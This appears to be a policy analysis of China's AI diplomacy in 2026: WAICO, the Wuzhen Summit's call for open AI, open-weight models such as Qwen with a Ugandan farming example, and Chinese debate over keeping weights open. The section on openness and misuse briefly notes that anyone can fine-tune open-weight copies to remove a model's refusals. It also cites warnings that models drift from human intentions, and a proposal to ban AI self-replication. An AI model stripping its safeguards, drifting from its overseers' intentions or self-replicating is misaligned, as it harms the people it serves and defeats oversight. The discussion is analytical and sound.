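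The places are a Chinese programme, not part of WAICO's budget. Chatham House expects China to provide them through the regional centres, so a country could probably benefit without joining anything. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), wrote in August 2026 that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would work (*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, CEIAS, 2026). The UN is also working on AI capacity building. Guterres said in Shanghai that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for this work, and that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development.

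### Two ways of exporting AI

WAICO is a recent addition to a much older Chinese effort. Through the Digital Silk Road, the technology arm of the Belt and Road, Chinese companies have sold 5G networks and facial recognition systems across Asia, Africa, Latin America and parts of Europe. Basu argues that Beijing used to seek influence mainly through such equipment and the technical standards built into it, but now also wants to shape the rules and institutions. He expects China to use WAICO to settle common positions among members before UN debates, and to link centres it already runs, such as the China-BRICS AI centre that opened in Shanghai in January 2025 and another with Laos.

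China has also used regional summits to collect endorsements. In September 2025 the leaders of the SCO countries issued a statement on AI that welcomed the UN resolution on capacity building, China's 2024 plan and the Group of Friends, according to GMT8 Press (2025). The translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists nine countries as parties, all of which have since signed the WAICO agreement. India belongs to the SCO but is not among the nine and has not joined WAICO.

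By contrast, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that Washington wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips to models. The administration's AI Action Plan, as Basu describes it, has little diplomatic content beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In early 2026 the United States also left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity skills, and the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online.

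The two governments presented these positions at a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026, the week before the WAICO signing. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, citing Reuters, reports that American officials warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality.

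Chinese commentators often describe this as a choice between sharing and hoarding. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes a Chinese research institute's version, in which an inclusive, open-source path led by China competes with an American one of export controls and exclusive blocs. But each government wants other countries to use its own companies' technology, and WAICO's second priority, matching supply with demand, would serve that purpose for China. The two differ mainly in their methods. China has combined its sales with some free training and a forum where buyers have a seat. American products are often better, but buyers have to worry that Washington will change the terms. Blablová cites abrupt changes in American policy on foreign access to Anthropic's models as a reason China may look like the steadier partner.

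### How much support the signatures show

In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had neither explicitly endorsed China's diplomatic push on AI nor backed the institutions it proposed. He was right about the institutions at the time, since no country had formally announced that it would join WAICO, but that part of his assessment was out of date two months later. The signatories include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Senegal and South Africa, which all hold competitive elections and have working relationships with Western governments, so the group is not limited to close partners of Beijing that lack other options.

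He argued more broadly that developing countries take what they find useful from China, the EU and the United States without adopting anyone's whole model, and the pattern of signatures is consistent with that. Fewer countries have taken part at each step that required a greater commitment. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the 2024 resolution, fewer than eighty joined the Group of Friends, 38 signed the WAICO agreement, and only China had ratified it by early November. Parliaments are slow, so the number of ratifications will probably rise. But India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, all members of BRICS, are not among the signatories. Neither is Thailand, whose prime minister spoke at the 2026 WAIC and mainly wanted help against online scams.

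Critics disagree about what WAICO is for. Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argues in the same CEIAS collection that it will make state control of information seem normal. It can do this without replacing any existing body, by bringing governments together, training their officials and coordinating research until Chinese practice looks like ordinary good practice. Members can then argue for that practice in more influential forums. Caster is especially troubled that Serbia, a European state, gave the organization early legitimacy, but he describes China's bid for leadership so far as "more aspirational than impactful".

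Blablová thinks it may be a mistake to start from norms. To her, WAICO seems mostly to bring together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and its vagueness is typical of recent Chinese initiatives. She expects China to gain a wider set of partners, a standing group of supporters at the UN and new opportunities for its AI companies. Any rules would spread through the models and infrastructure that countries install rather than through documents. She adds that WAICO could encourage better safety testing, which would be useful because some leading Chinese models are easier to misuse than Western ones.

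Caster and Blablová both expect Chinese norms to spread along with practical help, and both would predict the same first few years of courses, seminars and cooperation centres. They differ over how much the organization itself adds. The founding agreement gives Caster's view some support, since it creates a Council that can set up working groups on any subject. The programmes announced so far fit Blablová's view better, because China could have offered the training places, the regional centres and the weather system without a new organization.

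Chinese officials and several members describe WAICO as filling a gap that others left. Xi called it an answer to the Global South. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution in global AI, though he had a stake in it, having offered to host its Central Asian office. An Asian diplomat was more reserved, telling Reuters, in remarks quoted by TNW, that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

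Earlier AI governance initiatives did leave some governments out, and at least some of those governments now belong to one. It is less clear whether membership is what they most need. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results in his speech in Shanghai, including wider access to advanced models and computing power. Developing countries can already download many Chinese models for free, but they need expensive hardware to run the largest ones, and Xi's main offers did not include hardware.

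## The 2026 Wuzhen Summit and its call for open AI

The main policy document of the 2026 Wuzhen Summit, held from 2 to 5 November, was a WIC proposal for countries to build and share computing hardware. Xi's main offers in Shanghai that July had not included such hardware. The summit's broader message was that AI should be open, with developers publishing their models for anyone to use and governments letting technology cross borders.

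### Guests and speeches

About 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions attended the summit, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). Ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries met separately to discuss "people-centered" AI and its governance.

In his keynote speech, Premier Li Qiang said China would respect other countries' legitimate cybersecurity concerns but opposed the creation of a "digital iron curtain", according to *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) in the Global Times. The foreign ministry repeated the phrase the same day. Li was almost certainly referring to American restrictions on chips and on Chinese technology. The phrase could also describe China's own blocking of foreign websites, but under the principle of cyber sovereignty, states have the right to do this. Each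 government can also use the word "legitimate" to excuse its own barriers.

Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister and labour minister, told the summit that "what we want is open-source and inclusive AI" and praised it as showing "a way of common governance", according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). Her praise helped a conference that the major Western countries had largely boycotted, though a labour minister's speech does not commit Spain or the EU to anything. Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general who had sent a video message in 2024, asked the audience to put the principle of openness into practice and produce tangible results.

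Visitors from technical bodies had more practical interests. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs a group on digital identity at the ITU, told the Global Times that she had come to learn about Chinese work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) reported that Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, hoped Wuzhen would do more to coordinate standards. Hu Naying of CAICT said that bodies such as the ITU write the technical specifications, while Wuzhen brings people together to agree on ideas. This modest role matches what the WIC had done up to then.

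The 2023 Initiative had little visible part in the summit. Science and Technology Daily and Xinhua both summarized the event without mentioning it. One of the 27 sub-forums was about cyberspace cooperation under the Global Governance Initiative, a separate 2025 proposal about international institutions in general.

### The Action Initiative

On 4 November the WIC released the *Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence*. WIC secretary-general Ren Xianliang told a closing press conference that the initiative contained 18 proposals under four headings (Tang, 2026, *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕 达成多项成果共识*). The headings are openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusiveness.

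State television summarized the argument in a short item that the financial site JRJ carried as *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (JRJ, 2026). Computing power, data and talent matter more and more in AI, but they are highly concentrated. Only a few countries and companies can develop and use foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which others build, and this could open a new digital divide. The Action Initiative asks countries to respond in four ways:

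- **Shared pools of computing power.** Large models need many specialized chips, which most universities and small companies cannot afford. In a pool, several countries would build or connect data centres and let each other's developers use them.
- **Shared datasets.** Developers need large amounts of good text, speech and images, which are scarce for languages that few people write online.
- **A seed fund for open source.** This would pay for projects at an early stage. Open-source projects often struggle to raise money because they give their product away.
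- **Local development on open models.** Countries in the Global South would get support to adapt an existing open model to their own needs instead of training one from nothing.

Neither the summary on JRJ nor Tang's account of the press conference gives a size for the fund, a deadline, or a body that would run the computing pools or pay for them. Tang's account also names no government that has endorsed the text. The lack of an operator matters most for the pools, because somebody has to buy the chips, pay for the electricity and decide whose work goes first.

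At the same forum, the WIC launched a programme to support research, events and publications on Xi's slogan of a "community with a shared future in cyberspace". *开源开放 共建共享* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that a WIC official explained who can apply and how the organization will review applications. The WIC has not announced a comparable procedure for supporting open-source AI.

In the open-source clause of the 2023 Initiative, China blamed "exclusive groups", monopolies and coercive measures for holding others back. The 2026 Action Initiative instead says the obstacle is that too few countries and companies have the means to build AI. China is one of the countries that do. The Action Initiative also recognizes that free software is of limited use without chips or data.

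Most of what the WIC called on everyone to do was already Chinese government policy. On 17 July 2026, the day after the WAICO signing, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, published an eight-part plan, *人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026). It includes affordable computing services for developing countries, jointly built datasets in many languages, international open-source communities, and support for countries that adapt open models locally. Of the four ideas in the television summary, only the seed fund is missing from the July plan.

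### What an open-weight model offers: the case of Sunflower

When Chinese officials talk about open-source AI, they usually mean open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Open source in the strict sense also requires the code and enough information about the training data for others to rebuild the system. Most well-known Chinese models do not meet that standard.

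Xinhua gives an example from Uganda. Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist, used Alibaba's open model Qwen to develop Sunflower, which gives farmers weather and farming advice in local languages. He chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customize.

Training a language model from scratch takes a large budget and far more text than exists in most Ugandan languages. An open-weight model has already learned grammar, general knowledge and some reasoning from other languages. A local team can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a much smaller collection of local text and farming information. The team can then run the result on its own computers or rent them from any provider. Alibaba charges nothing per question, does not see what farmers ask, and cannot switch off a copy that someone else is running. Customers can reach a closed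 model only through its developer's servers, so the developer sets the price, can see the questions and can cut off access.

Some dependence remains. The team must still buy or rent chips, which are probably made abroad. It inherits whatever Alibaba's engineers put into the model, including errors, gaps and the way it answers political questions, and without the training data it can find these only by testing. It also relies on Alibaba for better base models. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Sunflower would keep working but slowly fall behind, unless Mwebaze moved to another company's model and repeated the fine-tuning. The team is still much less dependent than a customer whose supplier can cut off service overnight.

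Xinhua does not report how many farmers use Sunflower or whether it has improved their harvests, so the example shows only that an open model made the project easier to build.

Hardware is a bigger problem for the most capable models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched just before the WAIC in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A farming adviser can use a much smaller model, but a ministry that wanted to run its own copy of a model like Kimi K3 would need the kind of computing pool that the Action Initiative proposes.

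### How far Chinese models have spread

Chinese open models have passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026). *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (Economic Daily, 2026) reports over 4 billion downloads for Qwen alone, across more than 470 models. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, said at the summit that Chinese models were becoming the first choice of developers in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

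These figures are a poor measure of use. Downloads outnumber people on Earth, which is possible because one developer may download many versions and automated systems download the same files repeatedly. The counts also vary by source. In August, Chatham House cited a South China Morning Post figure of nearly one billion for Qwen. Either downloads quadrupled in three months or the two totals count different things. Even the lower figure is large, and the models have probably reached more developers outside China than any document from Wuzhen has.

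Open-weight models are useful for China's diplomacy. Chatham House argues that China's attempt to lead on AI governance would gain little support without models that people want. In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says China's strategy is to make open-weight systems the global default, especially in the Global South, where users care more about price and availability than about small differences in performance. Chinese officials can offer these models as a public good at little extra cost because the companies have already paid to train them.

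### Openness and misuse

A company that runs a closed model can block dangerous requests, ban abusive customers and fix a flaw for everyone at once. If it publishes the weights, it loses these controls over copies that other people run. Users can also fine-tune those copies to remove the model's refusals, and the company cannot recall the files.

Wang Jian, the AI Committee's founding chief chair, said in Wuzhen that open source does not mean there are no boundaries, and that balancing sharing with risk control is a test for the whole open-source community. In the People's Daily report, he does not say where the boundary should be. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, instead emphasized the benefits of openness, arguing that sharing new results and training methods speeds up breakthroughs. Both can be right, since the same release helps researchers and attackers.

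The AI Committee addressed such dangers in a new report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which Zeng Yi presented at the summit. According to the People's Daily, it maps the risks of the most advanced systems, reviews how governments and companies manage them, identifies the main gaps, which the newspaper does not name, and recommends closer international coordination. Coordination sounds milder than the binding obligations the committee proposed in 2025, though the newspaper's one-sentence summary does not show that the committee has dropped them.

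Zeng was more specific in comments to the Economic Daily. He warned that current models can drift from human intentions and produce harmful output, which is particularly dangerous in education, mental health and robotics. He wanted safeguards throughout a system's life, and said that even developing countries with little computing power should set up ways to assess risk. This matters especially for open models. If a health ministry runs its own modified copy of Qwen, Alibaba can no longer monitor it, so the ministry has to test the model itself or find somebody who can.

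Some Chinese experts have proposed firmer limits. At a forum that the World Internet Conference covered on its website, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering called for clearly labeling AI-generated content, making every AI agent traceable to someone accountable, and banning unrestricted self-replication by AI systems. Open weights make the traceability rule and the replication ban harder to enforce, because anyone can run an agent privately and copy it.

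### Whether China keeps its models open

The governments and companies that praise openness have reasons to limit it. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reported in August 2026 that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreign users download the companies' model weights. A ban would be hard to reconcile with the Chinese government's condemnation of digital iron curtains. It would also resemble the American export controls that China condemns, although China could defend it as a sovereign decision about its own technology.

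No general ban was in force by early November, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, on 4 November, the same day the WIC released the Action Initiative. Moonshot's open models include strong ones. In August, according to Chatham House, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a ranking of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. But Moonshot was not among the three companies named in the report of the talks, so its release does not show what officials told those companies.

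Alibaba was among them, but it launched its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November without publishing the weights. Around the same time, the Economic Daily's article on the summit quoted Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, as saying that only open source could make AI widespread.

Commercial reasons are enough to explain the decision. Alibaba had also kept its previous flagship, Qwen3-Max, closed in 2025, well before the reported talks. García Herrero points out that open weights destroy a developer's pricing power, because anyone can run the same model and charge less for it. A company can limit this loss by giving away smaller models, charging for the best one, and selling computing power to users of either. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute came close to describing this strategy when he told Gong and colleagues that the company was opening its whole range of AI technology, including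 access to cost-effective computing.

A closed flagship model matters little to a project like Sunflower as long as Alibaba keeps publishing smaller models. It matters more to governments that expect open weights to give them the best AI available, because they now depend on companies such as Moonshot to keep releasing their strongest models openly. The published summaries of the Action Initiative mention no commitment by any Chinese company to do so.
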